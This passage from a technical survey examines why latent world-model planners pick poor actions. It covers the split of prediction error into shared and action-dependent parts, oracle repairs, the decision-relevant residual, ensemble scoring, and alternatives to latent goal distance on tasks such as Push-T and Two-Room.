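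DRPE did not rank the trained networks reliably either. Across the seven networks, its rank correlation with success was +0.43, so networks with larger errors tended to do better, although seven models are too few to establish a trend. One network trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest DRPE, 0.011, but solved 4% of episodes because its rollouts drifted away from the states it had trained on. The best network, trained with extra weight on key pickups and door openings, solved 79%, and an equally weighted one solved 75%, a difference within the noise.

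DRPE also requires knowing which variables matter. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure tracked success no better than total error did. Mislabeling just the color bit as relevant weakened the correlation across the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Identifying the relevant variables is harder in a learned latent state because its coordinates are unlabeled.

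### The error that all candidates share

Min and colleagues need no list of relevant variables, because they compare the outcomes of different actions from the same start. They restore the simulator to one state, run $K$ candidate action sequences and encode each real outcome. Let $p_j$ be the predicted final latent state of candidate $j$, $\varepsilon_j$ its error (the predicted state minus the encoding of the real outcome), and $\bar\varepsilon$ the average error over the candidates. Then

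$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\varepsilon_j\|^2 = \|\bar\varepsilon\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\varepsilon_j - \bar\varepsilon\|^2$$

This equation is exact because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel. The term $\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2$ is the shared error, which Min and colleagues call center error. The remaining term is the action-dependent error, or response error, which measures how wrongly the model predicts the differences between candidates. In the earlier example of a worse predictor that chooses better, model A's error was entirely shared and model B's was entirely action-dependent.

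Shared error can still change the planner's choice. With squared goal distance, it changes the predicted cost gap between candidates $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle \bar\varepsilon,\, p_i - p_j\rangle$, so only the part of the shared shift along the line between the two predictions matters. Suppose two candidates really end at 1 and 2 on a line and the goal is at 0. If the model shifts both predictions by −3, they land at −2 and −1, and the planner picks the second candidate, which really ends farther from the goal. A shift at right angles to the line between the predictions changes neither the gap nor the choice, however large it is.

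### Repairing one part of the error at a time

To find out which part of the error matters in practice, Min and colleagues used the real outcomes to correct each part separately. One repair shifts all predictions by the same amount so that their average is correct, leaving only action-dependent error. The other corrects the differences between candidates but keeps the wrong average, leaving only shared error. They call these repairs oracles because a real agent doesn't know the outcomes when it plans.

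Min and colleagues applied the repairs to four model families on Push-T, Two-Room, Reacher and Cube, for 16 combinations of model and task. The families were PLDM, DreamerV3, DINO-WM and PreJEPA, which, like DINO-WM, predicts DINOv2 patch features. For each task, every model scored the same 300 candidates from each of 256 new starting states. The candidates came from the last round of a cross-entropy search with LeWorldModel. They compared the repairs on the rank correlation between predicted cost and physical distance from the goal, and on the average physical error of the 30 candidates with the lowest predicted cost.

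The shared error was larger than the action-dependent error in 14 of the 16 combinations, so correcting the average removed more of the squared error. But in 6 of those 14, correcting the differences led to better decisions on both measures. Its advantage in rank correlation ranged from 0.14 for DreamerV3 on Two-Room to 0.29 for PreJEPA on Reacher. In the other ten combinations, the shared error was smaller or at least one comparison was inconclusive. Correcting the average did not lead to clearly better decisions in any of the 16.

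DINO-WM on Reacher was an extreme case in an earlier test with 64 starts per task. Correcting the average removed 92% of the squared error but barely raised the rank correlation, from 0.633 without any repair to 0.635. Correcting the differences removed less than 8% of the error but raised the correlation to 0.836.

LeWorldModel gave a different result in a separate study with 64 starts per task. Min and colleagues corrected its predictions, averaged the 30 best candidates into one plan and executed that plan in the simulator. Correcting the average error worked better than correcting the action-dependent part on both Push-T and Reacher. The study used different models, candidates and scoring from the main one, and Min and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible. The six reversals show that the larger part of the error can be the less useful one to fix, but not that the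 action-dependent part is the right target for every model.

Min and colleagues also tried to explain the six reversals. The shared error would be harmless if it were at right angles to the differences between candidates. But this angle did not distinguish the six combinations from the others, so the geometry explains how a reversal can occur but does not predict where.

### Predicted endpoints against real ones

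Min and colleagues also compared how well the planner's cost ranks candidates when computed from predicted endpoints and from encodings of the real ones, using 64 starts per task and 300 candidates per start. Each cell below gives the cost's rank correlation with physical error, first for predicted endpoints and then for real ones.

| Model | Push-T | Two-Room | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
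| LeWorldModel | 0.19 → 0.63 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.46 → 0.98 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| PLDM | 0.27 → 0.55 | 0.09 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.74 | 0.00 → −0.05 |
| PreJEPA | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.08 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.02 → 0.29 | 0.14 → 0.70 | 0.27 → 0.74 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
| DINO-WM | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

On Push-T, replacing predicted endpoints with real ones improved both the ranking and the quality of the 30 best candidates for all five model families. This is strong evidence that prediction errors make these models miss good candidates, and that sufficiently accurate predictions would recover them. With LeWorldModel, the 30 candidates chosen from predicted endpoints and the 30 chosen from real ones shared only 2.6 to 4.1 members, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected by chance. On Cube, even perfect prediction would not improve the ranking,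 which suggests that the problem lies in the encoder or the goal distance.

Even in agents that solve most Push-T episodes, predicted endpoints rank candidates poorly. The choice of candidates is probably part of the reason, since by the last round of the search they are so similar that small errors are enough to change their order. Missing history also explains some of the poor ranking. When Min and colleagues gave PLDM the real frames from before the start, its correlation on Reacher rose from 0.44 to 0.72 with no change to the network.

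### Why the larger part changes with the candidates

The shared error was larger than the action-dependent error when models scored 300 candidates from a finished search. Min and colleagues also tested the same four model families on four different action sequences per start, and there the action-dependent error was larger in 15 of 16 combinations.

An invented example shows how one model can produce both results. Suppose a push of strength $u$ moves an object by $u$, but the model always predicts half that distance. For pushes of 9, 10 and 11, the errors are −4.5, −5 and −5.5, so the shared error is $5^2 = 25$ and the action-dependent error is only about 0.17. For pushes of −10, 0 and 10, the errors are 5, 0 and −5, so the shared error is zero and the action-dependent error is about 16.7. The model has the same fault in both cases, but its errors are nearly equal when the actions are similar.

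The number of candidates does not explain the difference. Errors unrelated across candidates would cancel more completely in an average of 300 than in an average of 4, so the shared part would be smaller in the larger pool. The model also matters, because 68% to 89% of LeWorldModel's error was shared in a test with four candidates per start. At least on Reacher, some of this shared error came from a mismatch between the model's training images and the test images.

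The cross-entropy method starts with widely scattered candidates and ends with similar ones, so the relative size of the two parts can change within a single planning call. A developer who reports which part is larger should also report how the candidates were chosen.

### Shared error in closed loop

Min and colleagues applied their repairs to fixed candidates, whereas a real agent also searches and replans. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, altered frozen LeWorldModel checkpoints and let the same planner run complete episodes. They split the effect of an action on the predicted latent state into a linear part and a remainder, and multiplied the remainder by a chosen factor. Setting the factor to zero, so that the remainder no longer distinguished between candidates, lowered success and raised the five-step prediction error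 in all nine settings they tried.

Milder changes affected success less predictably. To separate the effect of these changes from the size of the error, Zhu and colleagues added a constant offset to one version's final predictions until its five-step error matched another version's. The offset is the same for every candidate, so it adds only shared error. It raised the unmodified model's error by 55% on Two-Room, where success stayed at 90%; by 50% on Reacher, where success went from 82% to 88%; by 44% on Push-T, where success went from 96% to 94%; and by 12% on Cube, where success stayed at 72%. Each success rate comes from 50 episodes, so these changes are within noise, and the added error did no visible harm.

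Success rates still differed when the error was matched. On Cube, the version with the remainder reduced to three quarters solved 80% of episodes, while the original model with an offset solved 68% at almost the same error. But a difference of six episodes out of 50 is weak evidence for any one comparison. Zhu and colleagues' offset is the same in every situation, while a trained model's shared error varies with the starting state. That variation may be why repairing the shared error helped LeWorldModel in Min and colleagues' study.

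### What oracle repairs leave open about training

The comparison between the two repairs is uneven because correcting the average uses one true vector per start, whereas correcting the differences uses the true response of each of 300 candidates. If the second repair does better, that shows which information would be useful, but not how much data a network would need to learn it, or whether it could.

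Ordinary training mostly reduces the shared error. Min and colleagues evaluated LeWorldModel on a fixed set of candidates across its ten training epochs. On Push-T, the shared error fell by 88% between the first epoch and the last, while the action-dependent error fell by 22%. The rank correlation between predicted endpoints and physical error rose from 0.06 to 0.19. On Two-Room and Cube, the prediction error also fell, but the ranking did not clearly improve.

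Squared error can even reward a model for understating the effect of actions. Let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences between candidates relative to the true ones, and $c$ the cosine similarity between the two. The action-dependent error, as a share of the true variation, is

$$Q = 1 + g^2 - 2gc$$

For a positive $c$, the error is smallest at $g = c$. If $c$ is 0.4, predicted differences of the true size give an error of 1.2, and shrinking them to 0.4 of that size lowers it to 0.84. Min and colleagues found that on Push-T, after extra training with squared error, the predicted differences 20 model steps ahead shrank from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size, while their direction did not clearly improve.

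They then tried to remove the action-dependent error through further training. Starting from the released LeWorldModel for each of four tasks, they froze the encoder and trained the forward model on simulated candidates, using six objectives with three seeds each, for a total of 72 runs. One objective was plain squared error, and the others added terms for quantities such as the direction of the responses or the true step-by-step changes. They tested three of the objectives in closed loop on 256 episodes per task.

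| Task | Before extra training | Squared error | Plus true changes | Plus candidate geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 89.1% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Two-Room | 85.9% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Reacher | 59.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| Cube | 63.7% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 64.6% |

The added terms improved some measures of the response. On Reacher, the term for true changes lowered the action-dependent error five steps ahead by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. No added term produced a confirmed gain in closed-loop success on any task, though the intervals do not rule out gains of a few points. On Push-T, the extra training lowered success by 6.0 to 6.6 points, with or without an added term.

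*Dueling World Models* (2026) also targets action-dependent error, but it builds the correction into the network. Its forward model subtracts the average predicted effect of a sample of actions from the predicted effect of each one, which cancels any effect the actions share. Min and colleagues note that the design's gain in a gridworld did not carry over to a test with the cross-entropy method on continuous control tasks.

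Changing the training data worked much better in *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), which combines a policy and a forward model on one latent state. The system receives the physical state of a Push-T scene along with the image. Its planner samples 256 candidates, most of them near the policy's proposal, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. One version learned from 164 expert demonstrations, and the other learned from those plus simulated branches, made by adding noise to the expert's next eight actions at every fourth recorded state. Both versions had the same starting weights and number of training updates.

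The two versions predicted about equally well on recorded actions, with errors of 0.011 and 0.012 fifteen steps ahead. On random actions, the branches cut the typical error in the block's position from 14.8 to 7.1 pixels. The rank correlation between predicted and true costs rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and the agent's average coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%. The usual test on recorded data would have missed this improvement, which a test on actions like the planner's candidates would have detected. Pandya also replaced the learned scores with exact simulator costs but kept the learned proposals, which raised coverage by another 12.2 points.

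Even with better prediction, planning did not outperform imitation here. A policy trained only to copy the demonstrations reached 78.3% coverage without planning. The planner also still overestimated progress, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. The plans it chose were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made 1.2.

Pandya's result and Min and colleagues' probably differ because the two studies started with different models. Pandya's first model was trained only on actions that experts chose, so the branches filled a large gap in its data. Min and colleagues' model already solved 89% of Push-T episodes. They also gave branch data to every version they trained, so their comparison measures the effect of training with different losses on the same data.

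A model that ranks fixed candidates better can still lead to worse planning. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) compares two variants of LeWorldModel on 30 scenes with 64 candidates each. The variant with the higher rank correlation (0.88 against 0.84) had a planning success rate 7.8 percentage points lower.

### The part of the cost error that can reorder candidates

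Lu and colleagues looked for a measure that shows which gains in prediction affect the planner's choice. They used LeWorldModel on Push-T, Two-Room, Reacher and Cube, and DINO-WM on Push-T and Wall (a navigation task). They trained each released model further with three recipes and three seeds per recipe, which gave 18 configurations of model, task and recipe. At each test state, they froze the last round of the cross-entropy search, drew 128 candidates and executed each in the simulator. The original and further-trained models then scored the same candidates.

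Let $q$ be a candidate's physical error after execution. The planner picks candidate $j$, the candidate $k^*$ has the lowest cost when the model scores real outcomes, and $m$ is physically the best. Regret then splits into two parts:

$$q_j - q_m = (q_j - q_{k^*}) + (q_{k^*} - q_m)$$

The difference $q_j - q_{k^*}$ is the selection part, which better prediction could remove. The difference $q_{k^*} - q_m$ is the objective part, which remains even with perfect prediction because the goal distance ranks the wrong candidate first. For example, if the planner's pick leaves a cube 5 cm from its target, the pick based on real outcomes leaves it 2 cm away, and the best candidate leaves it 1 cm away, then the selection part of the regret is 3 cm and the objective part is 1 cm.

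For the released models, the planner made wrong picks that real outcomes would have avoided in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, and wrong picks caused by the goal distance in 0% to 20%. The first kind was more common even on Cube, where Min and colleagues found that real endpoints rank candidates no better than chance. The two findings may be compatible because Lu and colleagues judged only the single best pick. The encoding of a real outcome may identify a cube that has reached its target without correctly ranking those that missed.

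Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 configurations, but it significantly improved selection in only seven of them on the candidates that Lu and colleagues used for development. One recipe cut the error on Cube by 23% and changed 80% of the picks, but 13% of picks improved, 16% got worse and the rest tied. Another recipe also cut DINO-WM's error on Push-T by 23%, and it closed half of the gap between the planner's picks and those made with real outcomes.

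To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues measured only the cost errors that can reorder candidates. Rescaling every predicted cost or adding a constant to it does not change the pick, so they look for the multiplier $a$ and constant $b$ that bring the predicted costs $\hat c_k$ as close as possible to the true costs $c_k$, and call what remains the decision-relevant residual:

$$\text{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\ \max_k \left| a\hat c_k + b - c_k \right|$$

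The adjusted costs lead to the same pick, so the earlier bound on regret by twice the largest cost gap applies to them:

$$c_j - c_{k^*} \le 2\,\text{DRR}$$

Like the earlier bound, this one concerns latent distance rather than physical error. Lu and colleagues' experiments used an average version. If the ordinary correlation $r$ between predicted and true costs within a state is positive, this version equals $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a residual of 0.6.

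Across the 18 configurations, the reduction in the residual on the development candidates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in selection on separate test candidates. The correlation was 0.61 for the reduction in squared prediction error. In the two cases with equal error reductions, the residual fell by different amounts. Training lowered DINO-WM's residual on Push-T by 19% and closed 57% of the selection gap on the test candidates. On Cube, it lowered the residual by 3% and closed 8% of the gap, which is indistinguishable from no change.

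The residual's advantage over prediction error, a correlation of 0.82 against 0.61, is uncertain. With 18 configurations, the true correlations could plausibly lie between 0.57 and 0.93 for the residual and between 0.20 and 0.84 for prediction error. The configurations are also not independent, because they come from only six pairs of model and task. Lu and colleagues had preregistered a different predictor, the change in how often the model orders two candidates correctly, and its correlation was 0.73. Lower prediction error was still a fairly good sign of better planning. The improvement in their experiments was clear on Push-T in both model families and small or absent elsewhere.

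*Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) reports similar figures for compressed models, which store their numbers at lower precision. Training them to match the full-precision model's predictions reduced selection regret by 57.1% over 200 fixed sets of candidates. Lower error usually meant better choices, but regret rose in 19 of the sets, including 16 where prediction error had fallen.

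### Averaging the scores of three models

The residual can also shrink without any change to a single model, if the planner combines several. Lu and colleagues trained three models that differ in random seed and let all of them score every candidate. They standardize each model's costs over the candidates, so that no model dominates because its costs are larger, and write $s_m(k)$ for the standardized cost that model $m$ gives to candidate $k$. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest

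$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} s_m(k) + \beta\,\text{std}_m\, s_m(k)$$

The second term penalizes candidates on which the models disagree, and Lu and colleagues fixed $\beta = 1$ before testing. The average makes chance underestimates less likely. If the three models' errors were independent, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, but models that differ only in seed share most of their errors. Lu and colleagues estimated the unshared part at 0% to 28%, depending on the configuration.

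On fixed candidates, the rule selected better than single models in 12 of 18 configurations, with a median gain of 1.6% of the gap between single-model selection and selection with real outcomes. Without the penalty, it selected better in 16 of 18, with a median gain of 2.2%. Training one model three times longer, for the same total amount of training, did worse than stopping at the usual point.

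In closed loop, the largest confirmed gain was on Push-T with LeWorldModel, over 250 test scenes.

| Agent | Push-T success |
|---|---|
| Released model | 88.0% |
| One model after further training | 89.6% |
| The same, with three times as many candidates | 89.3% |
| One model with the averaged weights of three | 89.6% |
| Three models with averaged scores | 92.0% |

The gain over a single further-trained model was 2.4 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.5. Searching three times as many candidates with one model did not help, so extra computation does not explain the gain. But Push-T was the favorable case. Across the nine comparisons with LeWorldModel that Lu and colleagues preregistered, the average gain was 0.5 points, and the rule was better in six. The rule also takes about three times as long, at 74 seconds instead of 24 for one planning call with DINO-WM on Wall. Averaging does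 not remove errors that all three models share, and it cannot correct a goal distance that scores the wrong outcome as better.

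## Experiments on the distance used to judge predicted outcomes

Even a perfect forward model leads to bad choices if the goal distance does not reflect progress. In Two-Room, a wall with one doorway divides the floor. Suppose the agent stands against the wall, the goal is 20 units away on the other side, and the doorway is 50 units along the wall. Staying put leaves the agent 20 units from the goal, while moving to the doorway leaves it about 54 units away. A planner that predicts only as far as the doorway and compares straight-line distances will therefore keep the agent at the wall.

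Real planners compare latent distances, which can guide planning better or worse than straight-line distances. In 2026, several groups measured how well latent distances guide planning and tried to replace them.

### Latent distance on Two-Room

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of Two-Room goals 25 moves away but only 26% of goals 100 moves away. The planner looked 25 moves ahead in both cases.

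Singh first checked the forward model on recorded actions, dividing its error by the error of assuming that nothing changes. The ratio was 0.09 after 25 moves, which is as far ahead as the planner looked, and 0.19 after 75, so the predictions were still informative at three times that distance. Singh then encoded images of recorded positions and compared latent distance with real distance for 7,140 pairs.

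| Real distance (units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 | 0.12 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 | −0.03 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | falling |

Over all pairs, the correlation between squared latent distance and real distance was 0.426, and most of that correlation came from short distances. Beyond about 80 units the latent distance is nearly flat, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can lower a candidate's cost. Consistent with this, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began in 26 of 37 failed episodes.

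Singh does not explain the plateau, but its height suggests a cause. LeWorldModel's regularizer pushes latent states toward a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions, where two unrelated points typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart. Once two positions are more than a short way apart, the encoder may therefore place them about as far from each other as two unrelated images.

The latent state still contains the position, since a linear map recovers it with an average error of 1.7 units. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, found that the directions encoding position contribute only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared goal distance on Two-Room. The regularizer's target, a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, also gives position little weight, because two of 192 directions would contribute about 1%. When they computed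 the distance from only the position directions, success rose from 1.7% to 90.8% with the same model and planner. With the full distance, a search with 1,000 candidates per round reached only 2.5%.

### Learned costs in place of the distance

Singh tried two replacements for the distance without retraining the encoder or forward model. One decodes positions with the linear map and measures the distance between them. The other is a small network trained on pairs of frames from the same recording to estimate how many steps separate them. Each figure below comes from 50 episodes.

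| Model and goal | Latent distance | Decoded position | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction, 25 moves away | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's reproduction, 100 moves away | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Released LeWorldModel, 100 moves away | 14% | 70% | 34% |

The gains on distant goals are far too large to be noise. They are also better evidence against latent distance than the rollout test, which used recorded actions rather than the planner's candidates. The number of steps is a natural measure here because it includes the detour through the doorway. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the estimated number of steps was 24% higher across the wall than within a room, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. This may be why estimated steps did better than decoded position on Singh's model, though the gap between 98% and 88% is only five episodes.

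On the released weights, planning with the learned cost solved 34% of episodes, against 70% with the simple linear cost. Singh attributes this to the released model's less accurate predictions. The step-estimating network was trained on encodings of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted latent states. Its error rose by 74% on the released model's predictions, compared with 3% on the reproduction's. Training the network on predicted states as well cut the 74% increase to 11%, but the 34% success rate was measured after that correction, so the explanation is incomplete. The corrected network's average error on predicted states was 8.2 steps, smaller than the 12.9 steps of the network that solved 98% of episodes with the reproduction. Singh measured these errors on recorded actions, and they may be larger on the planner's candidate actions.

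Singh also compared four checkpoints and reports that success on distant goals rises as latent distance ranks real distances more accurately, and falls as one-step predictions become more accurate. The data support the first claim, with rank correlations of 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42 for checkpoints with success rates of 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. They do not support the second, because the released checkpoint had a larger one-step error than the reproduction (0.410 against 0.116) and a lower success rate (14% against 26%). When the planner minimized estimated steps, the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error reached 98% success, above the best result of any other checkpoint, so a poor distance measure can hide the benefit of accurate predictions.

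Li, Wang and colleagues trained a similar cost function on 100,000 pairs of frames. On distant Two-Room goals, it raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% with LeWorldModel and from 32.7% to 84.0% with PLDM. The agent solved no episodes when the time labels were shuffled, so the gain came from the timing information. The results also depended on which places the recordings covered. With the learned cost function, the agent solved every episode when coverage was balanced, but none when few recordings passed through the doorway.

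The gains were smaller outside navigation. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.0% on Reacher and from 6.7% to 11.0% on Cube. On Push-T, learned costs brought no significant gain for goals 25 moves away, where planning with latent distance already succeeded 88% of the time. For goals 50 moves away, combining learned cost with latent distance raised success from 40.0% to 52.7%.

### Training the latent space to order outcomes correctly

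A developer can also keep the distance and change the latent space. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, distinguish between a latent space that contains the information a task needs and one in which distance orders candidates correctly. They call the second property decision-metric alignment. For any two candidates $i$ and $j$, it requires

$$c_{\text{lat}}(i) < c_{\text{lat}}(j) \iff c_{\text{real}}(i) < c_{\text{real}}(j)$$

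where $c_{\text{lat}}$ is the goal distance and $c_{\text{real}}$ the real cost. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the rollout error is at most $\epsilon$ for every candidate. Then

$$\mu\, c_{\text{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\text{lat}} \;\le\; L\, c_{\text{real}} + \epsilon$$

so the planner is certain to prefer $i$ to $j$ if $\mu\, c_{\text{real}}(j) > L\, c_{\text{real}}(i) + 2\epsilon$. With $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and perfect predictions, a candidate that ends 10 units from the goal is certain to beat only those that end more than 15 units away. A rollout error of 1 raises the 15 to 17. Better prediction narrows the range of possible mistakes but cannot remove the part due to the encoder.

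To measure alignment, Wang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between latent and real costs over 64 random candidates for each of 30 start-and-goal pairs. They then added two losses to LeWorldModel's training. One requires a small network to recover the action from two consecutive latent states, and the other requires a second small network to predict a demonstrator's action from the current and goal latent states. They discarded both networks after training, so the planner does not change. The table gives results on Push-T after one epoch.

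| Training | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With action recovery and goal-based action prediction | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Probes for the state and actions did about equally well on all three models, so the amount of readable information does not explain the differences in success. Alignment explains only part of them, since the last model's success rate was 28.7 points higher than the second's with no better rank correlation. Among the 30 best candidates at the end of a search, the correlation was near zero for every model. The advantage of the model with both losses also shrank with training. After ten epochs, it was 2.7 points above LeWorldModel's published result on Push-T, 1.3 on Reacher, 6.7 on Cube and 9.0 on Two-Room. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller gains may be noise.

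*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RC-aux, a training method that deals with obstacles more directly. RC-aux trains a network $R(z, z', h)$ to estimate whether an agent can get from latent state $z$ to latent state $z'$ within $h$ steps. If $z'$ occurs 10 steps after $z$ in a recording, the label is 1 for $h \ge 10$ and 0 for smaller $h$. Without the zeros, the network could ignore $h$ and just detect whether two images come from the same recording. The labels are imperfect because a recording that takes a roundabout route makes two nearby places seem far apart.

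The planner then lowers the cost of candidates that pass through a state from which the goal is reachable in the remaining time:

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 \cdot \max(m,\; 1 - \lambda R)$$

Here $R$ is the highest estimate along the predicted path, $\lambda$ sets its influence, and $m$ is a small floor that keeps the cost positive. RC-aux also replaces the one-step prediction loss with a loss over several rollout steps. Li, Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel given the same amount of extra training.

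| Task | LeWorldModel | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Two-Room | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gains are largest on the two tasks with walls, but the reachability loss was not their only cause. When the planner used the ordinary goal distance, the multi-step prediction loss alone raised success on Wall from 52.8% to 69.6%, more than the reachability loss alone (60.0%). On Two-Room, the reachability loss helped more, raising success from 84.8% to 92.4%, compared with 86.4% for the prediction loss. Training for longer predictions can therefore help as much as correcting the distance, even in a task built around an obstacle.

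### Scoring the state the agent will reach

Many agents execute only the first part of a plan before planning again, but the planner scores the state at the end of the whole plan. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. Suppose a plan covers 25 steps and the agent executes five. A plan that waits for five steps and then goes to the goal can end as close to it as one that sets off at once. If the planner chooses to wait every time, the agent never moves.

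Performance on Push-T and Two-Room recovered when plans were scored on the state predicted after the moves the agent would execute. Summing the distance over every step restored performance on much of a broader set of standard tasks. The problem does not arise with the LeWorldModel settings described earlier, in which the agent executes all 25 moves.

Better timing was not enough to solve most episodes of Far Door, a deceptive version of Two-Room. The best latent cost solved 26.5%, while methods that steer through intermediate waypoints solved 78.8% to 92.7%. Scoring the near future probably cannot help when the first moves toward a door increase the distance to the goal.

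### Using the training objective as the cost

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, do without a separate distance. Their model, S-JEPA, learns by denoising. Training adds noise to the latent state that really followed, and the network must recover the clean version from the noisy copy, the recent frames and the actions. At planning time, the goal takes the place of the real future:

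$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_\tau \lambda_\tau\, \mathbb{E}\left\| f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \right\|^2$$

Here $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise of level $\tau$, $c$ is the recent history, $a$ is the candidate action sequence, and $\lambda_\tau$ is the weight of that noise level. If the actions make the goal a likely outcome, the network restores the goal accurately from its noisy version and the cost is low. With suitable weights, this cost is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the negative log-probability of the goal given the actions.

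At the highest noise level, the noisy goal contains no information, so the network's best output is the average outcome, and the cost is the ordinary squared goal distance. Lower noise levels can separate several possible outcomes. Suppose the goal is at 1, a hard push ends at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a gentle push always ends at 0.5. The ordinary distance is 0.25 for the gentle push and 1 for the hard push, so it favors the gentle push, which never reaches the goal. A cost based on the goal's probability favors the hard push, which reaches the goal half the time. In Hu and colleagues' test with uncertain outcomes, S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for the ordinary distance.

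On a real robot arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image, compared with 60 with the ordinary distance. On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, it completed 63% of 1,011 tasks from a written instruction, compared with 31% for the ordinary distance with a goal image. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the distance, because the competing forward models had the same architecture, data and training budget but a different training objective. For goals further ahead than the model was trained to predict, S-JEPA's distance ranks the correct actions no better than chance, so it would not help with Singh's distant goals without longer-range training.

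### Using the model only to judge proposals

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the forward model and the distance but uses them mainly to choose among ready-made candidates. The experiments use H-JEPA, a model whose upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones, on a maze task with a simulated ant robot. H-JEPA's usual planner refines candidates with up to 90 gradient steps. The first 10 steps lowered the real error at the end of the executed moves from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the real error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

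They then executed eight candidates from each of three sources, starting from 300 saved states.

| Source of candidates | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | Real error of the model's pick |
|---|---|---|
| Results of gradient search | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a network that receives the goal | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The same model and distance ranked recorded actions fairly well but ranked the results of a long search no better than chance. The optimizer's curse explains the difference. Although the ranking correlation was highest for recorded actions, the actions picked from them were the worst, because the method that retrieved them ignored the goal. On a larger set of 720 states, selecting among 100 proposals gave a real error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any stopping point tested.

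### Is prediction or the distance at fault?

Singh blames the distance, but Lu and colleagues found that prediction caused more wrong picks than the distance did in every model and task they tested. Min and colleagues found that the distance was uninformative on Cube even for real outcomes, but that on Push-T and Reacher real outcomes gave a much better ranking than predicted ones. Differences in the tests explain much of the disagreement.

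The most important difference is how far away the goals were. Singh's planner looked 25 moves ahead toward goals 100 moves away, so most candidates ended far from the goal, where latent distance hardly changes. Lu and colleagues used short tasks and judged each candidate after 25 moves. In Singh's own test with goals 25 moves away, replacing latent distance made no reliable difference.

The choice of candidates also affects the result. Lu and colleagues took theirs from the last round of a search guided by the same distance. If the distance has already led the search to the wall, no remaining candidate goes through the doorway, so the pick looks good compared with the others. On Two-Room, Li, Wang and colleagues found that the best of 300 candidates made 128 pixels of progress when their learned cost guided the search, but only 38 when latent distance did. Lu and colleagues' count may therefore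 understate the distance's share of failures in tasks that need a detour.

The encoder also matters. On Two-Room, Min and colleagues found that replacing predicted outcomes with real ones improved both the ranking and the quality of the 30 best candidates for DINO-WM, but only the ranking for LeWorldModel. Singh's diagnosis may therefore apply less to models with frozen DINOv2 features.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran a similar test on models that Terver and colleagues had released. In each of 144 episodes per task, they executed 64 candidates from the planner's last round and measured the regret of the top pick, scaled so that the best candidate scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

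| Task | Regret with predicted outcomes | Regret with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Metaworld | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Prediction errors caused nearly all the regret on PointMaze but little of it on Push-T. The Push-T result seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that using real outcomes improved the ranking there for every model family, but the two studies measured outcomes differently. Min and colleagues scored only the block's final position and angle, while Zhang and Li used the task's success test, which also counts the pusher, and judged only the top pick.

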